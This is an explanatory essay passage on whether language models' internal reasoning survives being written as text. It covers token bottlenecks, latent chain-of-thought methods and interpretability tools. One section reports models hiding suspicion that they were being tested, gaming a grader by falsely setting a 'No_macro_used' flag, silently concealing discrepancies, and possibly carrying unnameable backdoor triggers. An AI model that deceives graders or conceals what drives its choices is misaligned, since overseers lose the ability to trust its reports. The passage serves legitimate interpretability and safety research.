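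The philosopher John Haugeland explained this advantage in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). A digital system is discrete and has dependable ways to produce an item of a given type and recognise it later, so both steps can succeed perfectly. A handwritten copy of a poem can have exactly the same letters as the original, even in different ink and handwriting, whereas a copy of a painting always differs slightly from the original painting.

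Suppose a chain of people passes on the number 7, and each person adds a random error, typically about 0.1. After 100 people, the errors will typically add up to about 1, so the last person may well receive 6 or 8. Now suppose each person rounds to the nearest whole number before passing it on. An error then changes the number only if it exceeds 0.5 in a single handover. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of that happening in 100 handovers is less than one in ten thousand.

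A language model does something similar when it picks a token. If its final hidden state is slightly off, "green" may still be by far the most probable next word. If the model writes "green", the next pass begins with the same vector for "green" as always. The correction is incomplete because later positions can still attend to the hidden states that were slightly off. Rounding also makes large errors worse. If the hidden state is a little nearer to "blue" than to "green", the model will probably write "blue", and the text won't show that "green" was almost as probable. Sampling can also pick an improbable word by chance.

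### Small errors over many steps

Rounding protects a result while the model passes it on, but it can't correct a wrong step. Uncorrected mistakes compound even in a very reliable model. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of getting 100 steps right is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 99.9% per step, a model gets 100 steps right about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

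Errors that accumulate this way can look like a sudden failure to reason. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving a stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would solve the seven-disk puzzle about half the time and the ten-disk puzzle less than 1% of the time, even though its accuracy on each move is the same.

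*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles of increasing size. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Accumulated errors may explain part of this, but probably not all of it. The models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, and giving them the method for solving the puzzle didn't prevent the collapse.

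In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that a full list of moves for the largest puzzles was longer than the models were allowed to write, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Including unsolvable puzzles was a real mistake, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls Apple's results wrong and blames a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He may be right about the newer models, but he is describing his own company's products, and the article gives no test results to support him.

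Tal Linzen, whose lab at New York University published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning. This seems a better way to frame the question, because it separates whether a model can perform each step from whether it can perform a great many steps without a mistake.

Discrete steps allow voting, which can improve reliability. Two attempts at a move in the Tower of Hanoi either name the same disk and peg or they don't, so a program can count how many attempts agree. Suppose a model makes three independent attempts at each step, each right 99% of the time, and a program takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 steps of a task right rises from 37% with single attempts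 to 97% with voting.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves without an error. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) explains that MAKER splits the task into single steps and samples answers for each step until one leads by a fixed number of votes. If the required lead is three votes and each attempt is independently right 99.9% of the time, a wrong move wins only about once in a billion steps.

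Voting fails if a model makes the same mistake on most attempts, because the mistake then wins the vote. In MAKER, a few moves needed far more rounds of voting than the rest, but the errors were independent enough for the right move to win every time. The method also requires many calls to a model, more than three million even with three votes per move.

MAKER shows that the length of the puzzle was not itself the obstacle. It doesn't refute Apple's finding, because no single model wrote out the whole solution. Its designers also divided the task into single moves in advance, so the result is evidence about carrying out a plan, not about finding one. Twenty disks on three pegs have about 3.5 billion possible arrangements, so a short line of text, holding 32 bits of information, can record any of them. Each move in MAKER is a fresh task for a model that starts from text and can't read the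 hidden states behind earlier moves, so text alone carried the state of the puzzle through more than a million steps.

The same method would be much harder to apply to an argument in ordinary prose. Prose also consists of discrete tokens, but two good paragraphs rarely match word for word, so a program can't just count identical answers. Voting on each step requires results that are short enough to write down exactly and easy to compare.

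## What is lost when an internal state is turned into words

A line of text can record the position of twenty disks exactly, because the disks have only a fixed number of possible arrangements. Partway through a less tidy problem, a model's hidden states may contain half-formed plans, runner-up answers and degrees of confidence, yet each forward pass adds only one token to the text. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that natural language can't faithfully represent reasoning of this kind, so putting it into words inevitably loses information. This view rests on what can be called the bottleneck argument, which has three premises:

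1. A hidden state holds far more information than a token.
2. Later steps need some of the information that the token leaves out.
3. The token is the only way for that information to reach later steps.

If all three are true, a chain of thought can't be a complete carrier, however carefully the model writes it.

### Bits in a token and bits in a vector

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up $8{,}192 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ bits, about 7,700 times as many. These sizes are realistic for a large open model.

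That ratio exaggerates the loss, partly because storage is not the same as usable capacity. Two hidden states that differ only in the last binary digit of each number will almost always lead to the same next word. Chen and colleagues allow for this by counting only the bits that a model could reliably tell apart. They also compare whole chains of reasoning instead of single tokens:

$$\text{text} \le N \log_2 |\mathcal{V}|, \qquad \text{vectors} \le T\,g\,d\,B.$$

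Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the chain and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The latent version has $T$ steps with $g$ vectors each, and each vector has $d$ numbers that hold $B$ reliable bits apiece. The value of $B$ is not specified. If it were 2, one vector of 8,192 numbers would hold 16,384 bits. A written step of 30 tokens can hold up to 510 bits, so the vector would hold about 32 times as much, instead of 7,700 times. The model could also write more tokens, and about 7,700 of them could hold as much as the vector's full 131,072 bits.

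Real text carries far less than 17 bits per token, which pushes the ratio back up. The harder a token is to predict, the more information it carries. The standard measure is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible token. If a model gives "green" a probability of 98% and "blue" 2%, the entropy is about 0.14 bits. It would reach 17 bits only if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, and text generated that way would be random.

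In 1951 Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English texts and estimated from their guesses that each letter carries about 0.6 to 1.3 bits. At roughly four letters per token, that is two to five bits per token. A chain of thought may well carry less, because much of it repeats the question or follows from the previous line. At three bits per token, a 30-token step carries 90 bits, and the vector has about 180 times as many.

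The exact factor depends on guesses about $B$ and the text, but under any plausible guess a single token carries less information than a hidden state, so the first premise is true.

### Whether later steps need the rest

Entropy measures how surprising a text is, which is different from how useful it is. If a model always writes its most probable token, the question determines the whole chain of thought, so the entropy of the chain, given the question, is zero. By the formula above, the text then adds no information about the reasoning beyond what the question already provides. But the line "yellow, white, blue, red, green" is still very useful because it puts a finished result where the lowest layer can read it, so the next pass doesn't have to work through all the earlier shuffles.

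The same is true of vectors, since the question would determine those too. Counting bits therefore can't show whether later steps need the information a token leaves out, which depends on the task. In the five-cups example, about seven bits describe everything that matters about the past, so the thousands of extra bits a vector can hold add nothing useful.

If later steps often needed more than words can hold, a model that passed vectors from step to step should beat one that wrote its steps down. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on school mathematics problems, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It got 18.7% right without intermediate steps and 43.1% with written steps. The best of their main versions with vectors got 39.1%. When they replaced every token of the reasoning with a vector, accuracy came close to that of written steps but didn't exceed it.

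They also trained a separate decoder to recover the written steps from the vectors. It did worse on vectors later in the chain, which they attributed to small errors building up from one vector to the next. Written tokens avoid some of this buildup because choosing a token rounds off small errors.

These results count against the idea that vectors are better carriers merely because they are bigger, but they are only weak evidence against the second premise. GPT-2 is tiny, and the vectors that worked best had learned to reproduce written steps, so there was little reason for them to hold anything the text lacked. In school mathematics, people also already know how to write down the information needed for the next step.

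### A search with several live branches

The loss is easier to see in a problem where the right move isn't clear until later. Suppose a town has one-way streets. Streets lead from the start, S, to A and B, from A to C and D, and from B to E and F. Only F has a street to the goal, G. The model is given the streets in a random order and has to find a route from S to G.

A model that writes one place at a time has to choose between A and B before it knows where either leads. If it writes "A", it will go on to C or D, find a dead end, and have to come back. A vector could avoid the choice. Give each place its own direction in the vector space, and let the state after one step be an equal mixture of the two possibilities:

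$$\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac14 C + \tfrac14 D + \tfrac14 E + \tfrac14 F.$$

The arrow stands for following every street at once. One more step adds G to the mixture, so the search takes three steps without guessing. To give the route, the model would then have to trace it back from G. If every place had two exits and the goal were ten streets away, there would be 1,024 routes. Searching with the mixture would take only ten steps, while trying the routes one by one would take about 512 attempts on average.

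Chen and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that vectors can follow several lines of reasoning in parallel like this, but also experiments in which vectors that were supposed to hold reasoning steps held shortcuts instead. Larger searches may also cause trouble. With 1,024 places in the mixture, each has a weight of less than a thousandth, so a place that is faintly present becomes hard to distinguish from noise.

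Text can also keep branches open. The model could write "A or B", then "C, D, E or F", and lose nothing that matters to the search. It could even add weights, such as "probably B". But the lists can get long. The tenth line of the larger search would have to name 1,024 places. In a real town many routes pass through the same junctions, so the list would never be longer than the number of junctions, but it could still be very long. The advantage of a vector here is that it holds the branches more compactly.

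Another option is to write many separate chains of thought and hope one of them makes the right choices. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* that each chain commits to one token at a time, and alternatives remain only in other chains. They built PLaT, which plans in vectors and turns each vector into text only as a readout, without feeding the text back into the plan. They hoped this would keep more possibilities open.

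On school mathematics, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model trained with PLaT found the right answer at least once in 128 tries on 80.6% of problems. That was better than the other vector methods tested, but the same model trained to write its steps reached 93.2%. With only one try per problem, the model that wrote its steps got 50.0% right, and the PLaT model got 36.2%. Most school problems have few plausible wrong steps, so this is a weak test of whether vectors help with searching. It does show that committing to words needn't narrow the range of answers if a model can start again.

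### The way around the token

The third premise is false for a standard transformer, because attention also passes hidden states to later positions. If the model writes "A" while its hidden state also represents B as a good alternative, a later position may be able to use that information about B.

This helps less if the model doesn't discover that B is promising until near the top of the stack, because only the few layers above can read that result. The lower layers can read the "A" but not the result. They can work out again from the street list that B was promising, but that uses up layers a second time.

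The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for information that takes a lot of computation to produce, emerges late in the forward pass, and is needed for many later steps. In such cases, anything the token leaves out is effectively lost, even though the model could in principle recompute it.

### Turning a hidden state into text and back

The arithmetic puts limits on what text could carry, but it can't show how much of a real hidden state survives being put into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measured this directly on Claude models from Anthropic, the company where they work. Their method translates a hidden state into English, translates the English back into a vector, and compares the two vectors. Training repeats four steps:

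1. Run the target model on some text and copy the hidden state $h$ from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up.
2. Give $h$ to a second model, the verbalizer, which writes a description $z$ of it.
3. Give $z$ alone to a third model, the reconstructor, which produces a vector $\hat h$.
4. Adjust both models to make the squared distance $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$ smaller. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer match.

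The verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The distance measure does not favour readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each text. They also added a penalty that discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far.

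A translation's score is the share of variance it explains. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average hidden state, and 1 means it is perfect. After the initial training on summaries, the score was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions are under 500 tokens long. At 17 bits each, 500 tokens hold at most 8,500 bits, or 6.5% of the nominal size of the 8,192-number vector in the earlier example, so recovering most of the variance is impressive. This is partly because the reconstructor is itself a language model and can fill in what usually goes with a given description. Words can hold far more of a hidden state than a model normally writes down, but the description of one state is hundreds of times longer than the single token a model adds in each pass.

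Reconstructing an internal state seems to depend mostly on the meaning of its description. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Cutting a description to two or three sentences reduced their quality much more, as one would expect if the details carried information.

Many of those details are wrong, however. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were accurate about 64% of the time, while specific quotations and numbers were right only 24% of the time. Such a translation can still show a researcher roughly what a model's internal state is about. It would be useless for passing along intermediate results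 in long multiplication, because the next step needs the actual digits, not just the fact that they form "a three-digit product."

### What the descriptions contained and the reasoning left out

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one run, the model declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but descriptions of its hidden states included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 sets of test questions and scenarios, the descriptions showed signs that the model suspected an evaluation in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten sets, the model never stated the suspicion. For comparison, the method flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work.

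In another case, during training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions of its internal state mentioned misleading the grader, but its written output did not.

The verbalizer can invent things, so these descriptions need support from other evidence. Nobody can check directly what a model suspects, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could change how much a scenario looked like a test. When they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, signs of suspicion became rarer or stayed the same. They could also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changed. In a toy example, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one without mentioning the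 reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one hidden state, turned the edited text back into a vector, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. (The behaviour itself was fragile, and depended on small details of the setup.)

In one case, a model's answer depended on a number that had not appeared anywhere in the text. Researchers had Opus 4.6 do a sum with a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its internal state suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and later retrieved that result. A separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this.

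The model could easily have written "this may be a test" or "I make it 491". The verbalizer produced text of this sort, so the limited capacity of a token doesn't explain why the model left such statements out. A model may also have information that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to name the trigger, even if other methods can detect it. They don't know how common this is.

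### Which internal states have words

A good reconstruction score doesn't reveal whether the surviving part of a hidden state is the part that the model reasons with. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this by looking for the directions in a model's hidden states that prepare it to say particular words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates what a small change to a hidden state would do to the states at the top of the stack:

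$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The fraction measures how a change in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at the same position or a later one. The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many positions in a thousand texts. Combined with the model's usual way of turning a final hidden state into token probabilities, $J_\ell$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that the hidden state makes the model more likely to output that token at some point, even if it never does.

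Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. In its middle layers, the lens picked out "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. On 50 questions of this type, such swaps changed the answer as intended 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass, and the lens picked out 21, then 42, then 49 at successively higher layers.

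The part of a hidden state that the lens can put into words never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, and typically only about 25 of the word directions are active at once. But this part has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues found the model's representation of the unstated middle step without using the lens, then split it into the part that the lens could express and the rest. Swapping the expressible part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the expressible part.

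This weakens the strongest version of the bottleneck argument. Most of what a hidden state holds may have no corresponding word, but most of the intermediate results in these questions did. By a rough calculation, they might need only about 20 tokens of text. If any 25 words could be active from a vocabulary of 128,000, identifying them would take about 340 bits, which is the most that 20 tokens could carry. This leaves out how strongly each word is active, but it is far less than 131,072 bits. The variance missing from the autoencoders' reconstructions could therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on where it falls.

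Much of the remaining 90% seems to support work that the model does automatically. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was handling a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The model could also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, though numbers appeared when it was asked how long a line was. The next step usually doesn't need a written record of such things. For example, the model doesn't need a note that the passage is in Spanish because it can still read the passage itself.

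The study is also relevant to the search through the town. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In the lowest layers the hidden state reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way up it was close to one country or the other. So an ordinary model would probably turn "half A, half B" into a single place. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them showed up in the lens at once, and one or two in any single layer. But it could think about two things at once when told to, and training on blends might teach a model to keep them apart. For now, a vector can in principle represent a weighted mixture, but these models don't seem to hold one easily.

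When the researchers suppressed the most active word directions in the model's internal states, its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer immediately. They think the model was writing down some of what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

These findings are provisional because the lens has limits. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Some of its readings make no sense, and it finds almost nothing in the lowest third of the layers, which could be due to the model or a failure of the tool. Its output is also an unordered collection of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show how the model connects them. A sentence can express that connection, so in this respect written text may preserve more of a thought than the lens can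 detect.

### When the text holds enough

We can test whether the latest written line is complete by deleting everything between it and the original problem and seeing whether a fresh model continues just as well. Tracking cups, evaluating an expression and moving disks all pass this test. In each task, the result of a step comes from a fixed set of possibilities and has a short, exact name, which the model writes down.

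The model's account of its search through the town is complete only if it lists every place the model might still need to visit. Similarly, if a model suspects it is being tested and this affects its choices, its account is complete only if it states the suspicion. In both cases, the model could write down the missing information. But longer text takes more time and costs more money, and training that rewards only a correct final answer gives a model no particular reason to include everything that influenced it.

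Judgments that rest on many faint cues, such as "this looks like a bacterial infection", are harder to put into words without loss. If the next step is to choose an antibiotic, that line may be all the model needs. But if a test then comes back negative, the model has to reconsider the judgment, and the line doesn't record how close it came to choosing a virus instead. The model can reassess the case from the patient's notes if they are still in the text, but not from the written conclusion alone.

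## Models that reason without words

A written conclusion can leave out the faint cues that led to it, but a model doesn't have to put its conclusions into words. Several groups have built models that pass a vector, or a token that isn't a word, from one reasoning step to the next. Comparing these models helps to separate the benefits of natural language from those of discrete tokens or extra computation.

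### Feeding the last hidden state back

Most of this work descends from Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in December 2024. An ordinary model with $L$ layers picks a token $w_t$ at each position, and the next pass begins with that token's vector, $E(w_t)$. Coconut leaves out the token and begins the next pass with the hidden state from the top of the stack:

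$$\text{ordinary: } x_{t+1}^{1} = E(w_t), \qquad \text{Coconut: } x_{t+1}^{1} = x_t^{L+1}.$$

The model can take its last hidden state as its next input, in place of a word's embedding, because the two vectors have the same length. A marker in the text switches the model into this mode, and it then feeds back a fixed number of hidden states, which Hao and colleagues call continuous thoughts. A second marker switches it back to words for the answer. Each thought re-enters at the lowest layer, so it gives the model as many successive steps of computation as writing a token would, and it keeps all the numbers in the hidden state instead of reducing them to one word.

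An ordinary model can't do this well without further training, because it has never taken its own hidden states as input. Training starts with written solutions. Over later stages, continuous thoughts replace the first written step, then the first two, and so on until none remain.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2. On school mathematics problems, it got about 34% right, compared with about 17% for the same model answering immediately and 43% for a version that wrote its steps. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through a network of invented facts, Coconut scored 97% and the version that wrote its steps scored 78%.

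Later methods have narrowed the gap in mathematics. CODI (2025) trains a model to reason in vectors and, at certain points, to bring its hidden states closer to those of a version that writes out its steps. With GPT-2, it performed roughly as well as written reasoning. But *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) still describes methods of this kind as lagging behind written reasoning.

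### Feeding back a blend of words

A less drastic change keeps the vocabulary but doesn't choose from it. The model calculates a probability $p_i$ for every token $w_i$ as usual, and the next pass begins with the average of their vectors, weighted by probability:

$$x_{t+1}^{1} = \sum_i p_i\,E(w_i).$$

If the model gives "green" 70% and "blue" 30%, the next pass starts from 0.7 times the vector for "green" plus 0.3 times the vector for "blue". This preserves the uncertainty that choosing one word would discard, but nothing else from the hidden state. Blending also makes little difference when the model is confident, since a 98% probability for "green" produces almost the same vector as the word itself.

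Because the blend is made of vectors the model already uses, the method can work without further training. *Soft Thinking* (2025) reported gains of up to 2.5 percentage points, with up to 22% fewer tokens. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), Natasha Butt and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train models to reason with blends. These models did about as well as ones trained on ordinary tokens when given one attempt at a problem, and better when given 32. The best results came from models that were trained with blends and then switched back to ordinary words. The blends seem to have helped more with exploration during training than with carrying intermediate results.

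The small gains also fit Gurnee and colleagues' finding that an ordinary model turns a blend of two countries into a single country within the first half of its layers.

### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth changes how much the model computes before each token and leaves the token itself alone. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times within one forward pass, feeding the output of the last looped layer back into the first. Jonas Geiping and colleagues used this design in Huginn, a model from 2025. Huginn has two layers that run once at the start, four that loop, and two that run once at the end. With $r$ loops, a result can go through

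$$2 + 4r + 2$$

layers in succession. One loop gives 8 layers, four loops give 20, and 32 loops give 132, although the model stores the weights of only eight. If following one swap of the cups took one layer, Huginn could follow eight swaps in a single pass with one loop and 20 with four.

Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so a user can choose how many to run. Huginn stopped improving after about eight loops on a test of everyday common sense, but it benefited from more on school mathematics and programming. Each loop takes as much computing as four more layers would. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, but at the highest loop counts it does about as much computing per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

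A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and for long problems it needs to, because a fixed number of loops gives it a fixed depth. Two later looped models use fewer loops. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, also from 2025, runs 48 layers four times. That version and a 1.4-billion-parameter one matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, loops twice.

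Looping can also let a late result reach an early layer without first becoming a word. Attention in a looped model reads vectors saved from each loop at earlier positions, and these take up a lot of memory. Huginn can save memory by reusing the space. Suppose it runs ten loops but has room to save the vectors from only five. The sixth loop then overwrites what the first one saved, so the next token's first loop reads a result from the previous token's sixth. The number of hidden steps can therefore grow with the length of the text.

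### Tokens that are discrete but not words

Ramji and colleagues' method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary. These begin with random vectors and mean nothing. Training gives them a use in three steps:

1. The model reads a question, a full solution in words, a row of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can draw on the written solution, but the answer can draw only on the question and the abstract tokens. Anything the solution contributes to the answer has to come through those tokens.
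2. The researchers take the written solution away. The model produces abstract tokens from the question alone and learns to give the right answer after them.
3. After three rounds of the first two steps, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers, as judged by another language model, and so favours the abstract tokens that lead to them.

A row can contain at most 128 abstract tokens. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B solved 90.8% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, using an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. When trained to write its steps, it solved 92.6%, using 1,671 tokens. On questions that require linking facts from different documents, the abstract version scored 58.8 out of 100 and the written version 58.1.

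Coconut's reasoning steps are neither discrete nor in natural language, so if it does worse than written steps, either difference could be the reason. Abstract tokens are discrete, so they lack only the natural language. Their success suggests that a trained model can get most of the benefit of written steps from distinct items that it can read back, whether or not those items are English.

| Design | What the next token position starts from | Discrete? | Natural language? |
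|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | The vector of a word or piece of a word | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent depth | The same, after extra loops | Yes | Yes |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | The vector of a learned token | Yes | No |
| Blend of words | An average of many tokens' vectors | No | Only its ingredients |
| Coconut | The last hidden state | No | No |

The separation isn't perfect, because the answer can also attend to the hidden states above the abstract tokens. The tokens might then work like Pfau and colleagues' dots, giving the model room to compute, with little depending on which tokens they are. Ramji and colleagues tested this by shuffling the tokens before the model answered. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, so the order of the tokens matters, which couldn't be true of identical dots. But the original model scored about 82.8% before any of this training. The trained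 model seems to have relied on the abstract tokens for the improvement and to have solved most of the problems without them.

The experiments also didn't include a version with the same reinforcement learning but no abstract tokens. A model trained only on questions and answers scored 85.8%, and without that version it is hard to say how much of the remaining five points came from the tokens and how much from the extra training.

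On harder problems, the model apparently still did much of its working in words. The abstract version used an average of 3,438 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition. At most 128 of those could be abstract, so more than 3,300 were ordinary tokens.

Nobody knows what the abstract tokens mean, or whether they have stable meanings at all. During reinforcement learning, one token became far more common than the rest, and the distribution of token frequencies came to resemble that of words in human languages. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign of a learned "reasoning language", but the evidence is weak because even random typing produces a similar distribution.

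### Following many routes at once

In the earlier search through a town of one-way streets, a vector could hold several routes at once. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can search this way using continuous thoughts. In their version, the model is given a list of streets, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must identify which destination can be reached from the starting point.

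In their construction, the thought after $c$ steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v.$$

Here $V_c$ is the set of places within $c$ streets of the start, $|V_c|$ is the number of places in it, and $u_v$ is the direction in vector space that stands for place $v$. In the town, the first thought is $(S + A + B)/\sqrt{3}$.

The first layer labels each street with the places at its two ends. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every street that begins at a place it already contains, and adds the places those streets lead to. The rest of the layer removes noise and makes all the weights equal again. The second thought therefore contains S, A, B, C, D, E and F, and the third adds G. To answer, the model checks which destination overlaps with its final thought.

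If every place is within $D$ streets of the start, $D$ thoughts are enough. The best guarantee Zhu and colleagues could cite for written steps grows with $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of places, roughly because the number of streets can also grow with $n^2$. With 100 places, all within ten streets of the start, that means ten thoughts compared with something like 10,000 written steps.

The proof gives each place a direction perpendicular to all the others, so the vector needs at least as many numbers as there are places. A real problem also may not come with a clear list of places. But Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model on problems of this kind and found similar superpositions, although they had trained it only on single routes. A model can therefore learn the mechanism under favourable conditions.

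### Whether latent thoughts do the work

A model may improve after training with latent thoughts even if it doesn't use their content. Researchers can test this as they do with written steps, by changing the thoughts and checking whether the answer changes.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, December 2025) tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each reasoning either in words or in five Coconut thoughts. The researchers swapped the reasoning between questions from the MMLU exam, so that a model answered one question after reasoning about another. The swap cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4% when it reasoned in words, but barely changed it when it used Coconut thoughts (60.9% to 61.0%). Across the four models, the swap changed 53% to 75% of answers after written reasoning and 8% to 23% after latent reasoning.

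They also gave the models harmful requests and, while the models reasoned, pushed their hidden states in a direction associated with harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, this worked 50% of the time on written steps and 5% of the time on Coconut thoughts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 12% and 10%.

The swap may exaggerate how closely models follow written steps. With four options per question, copying the answer from an unrelated chain of thought would give the right answer about 25% of the time, and the accuracy of two of the models fell to almost exactly that. They may have copied the stated answer without using the steps. The test may also be unfair to Coconut. The researchers had trained the models on logic puzzles, and few MMLU questions need a long series of steps, so the models had little need for any thoughts.

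Li, Bai and colleagues also tested arithmetic in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (February 2026). They replaced one of six latent thoughts in Coconut and CODI with a vector of zeros and let the model continue. In several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers on school mathematics. On common-sense questions it mostly changed fewer than 10%. They also stopped the latent reasoning early. After the first few thoughts, models could already answer most of the common-sense questions they would ever get right, but they went on solving more mathematics problems up to the sixth thought. These models do appear to use some of their latent thoughts when a problem takes several steps.

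Changing one step in written reasoning mostly affected the next step, but in latent reasoning the effects often skipped to later steps rather than forming a simple chain. In Coconut, they frequently went from an early thought straight to the last. Li and colleagues also found that a model's output leaned towards one answer well before its hidden states had settled on it. The model may therefore keep several possible answers for a while, but this is far from showing the orderly search in the proof.

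A third test, from July 2026, casts doubt on using zeros. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to explain chess moves, then replaced the written explanations with continuous thoughts in stages. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. A version that reasoned in words reached 52% after reinforcement learning.

If the latent thoughts were working as a scratchpad, damaging them should have undone the gain. But performance stayed the same when Kshirsagar replaced them with one fixed vector for every board, or with random noise of matching size. Removing them lowered performance slightly. Only replacing them with zeros caused a collapse, to 1% legal moves before reinforcement learning and 9% after.

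A vector of zeros is probably so unlike the model's usual inputs that it breaks the computation, regardless of what the thoughts contained. This could also explain some of the changed answers that Li and colleagues observed, though it wouldn't easily explain why mathematics was affected more than common sense. Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning helped mainly by shaping the weights during training. But this is one independent researcher's work on one game, and the thoughts could still matter on tasks where the model has to keep track of a result.

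Hao and colleagues' experiments are more consistent with this account than Coconut's 97% accuracy on ProsQA suggests. When they kept Coconut's staged training but left out the continuous thoughts, the model still scored more than 95% on ProsQA. In school mathematics, leaving them out lowered accuracy from about 34% to 22%. The continuous thoughts therefore contributed little to the ProsQA result, the best-known success of latent thoughts, and considerably more to the less impressive result in mathematics.

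### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

All the looped models that researchers can examine are small. But The Information reported in early September 2026, as mentioned earlier, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, without confirming or denying the use of loops. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped design to keep the reasoning legible. That would confirm the use of loops, but Kahn's direct quotes from Pachocki don't include such a confirmation.

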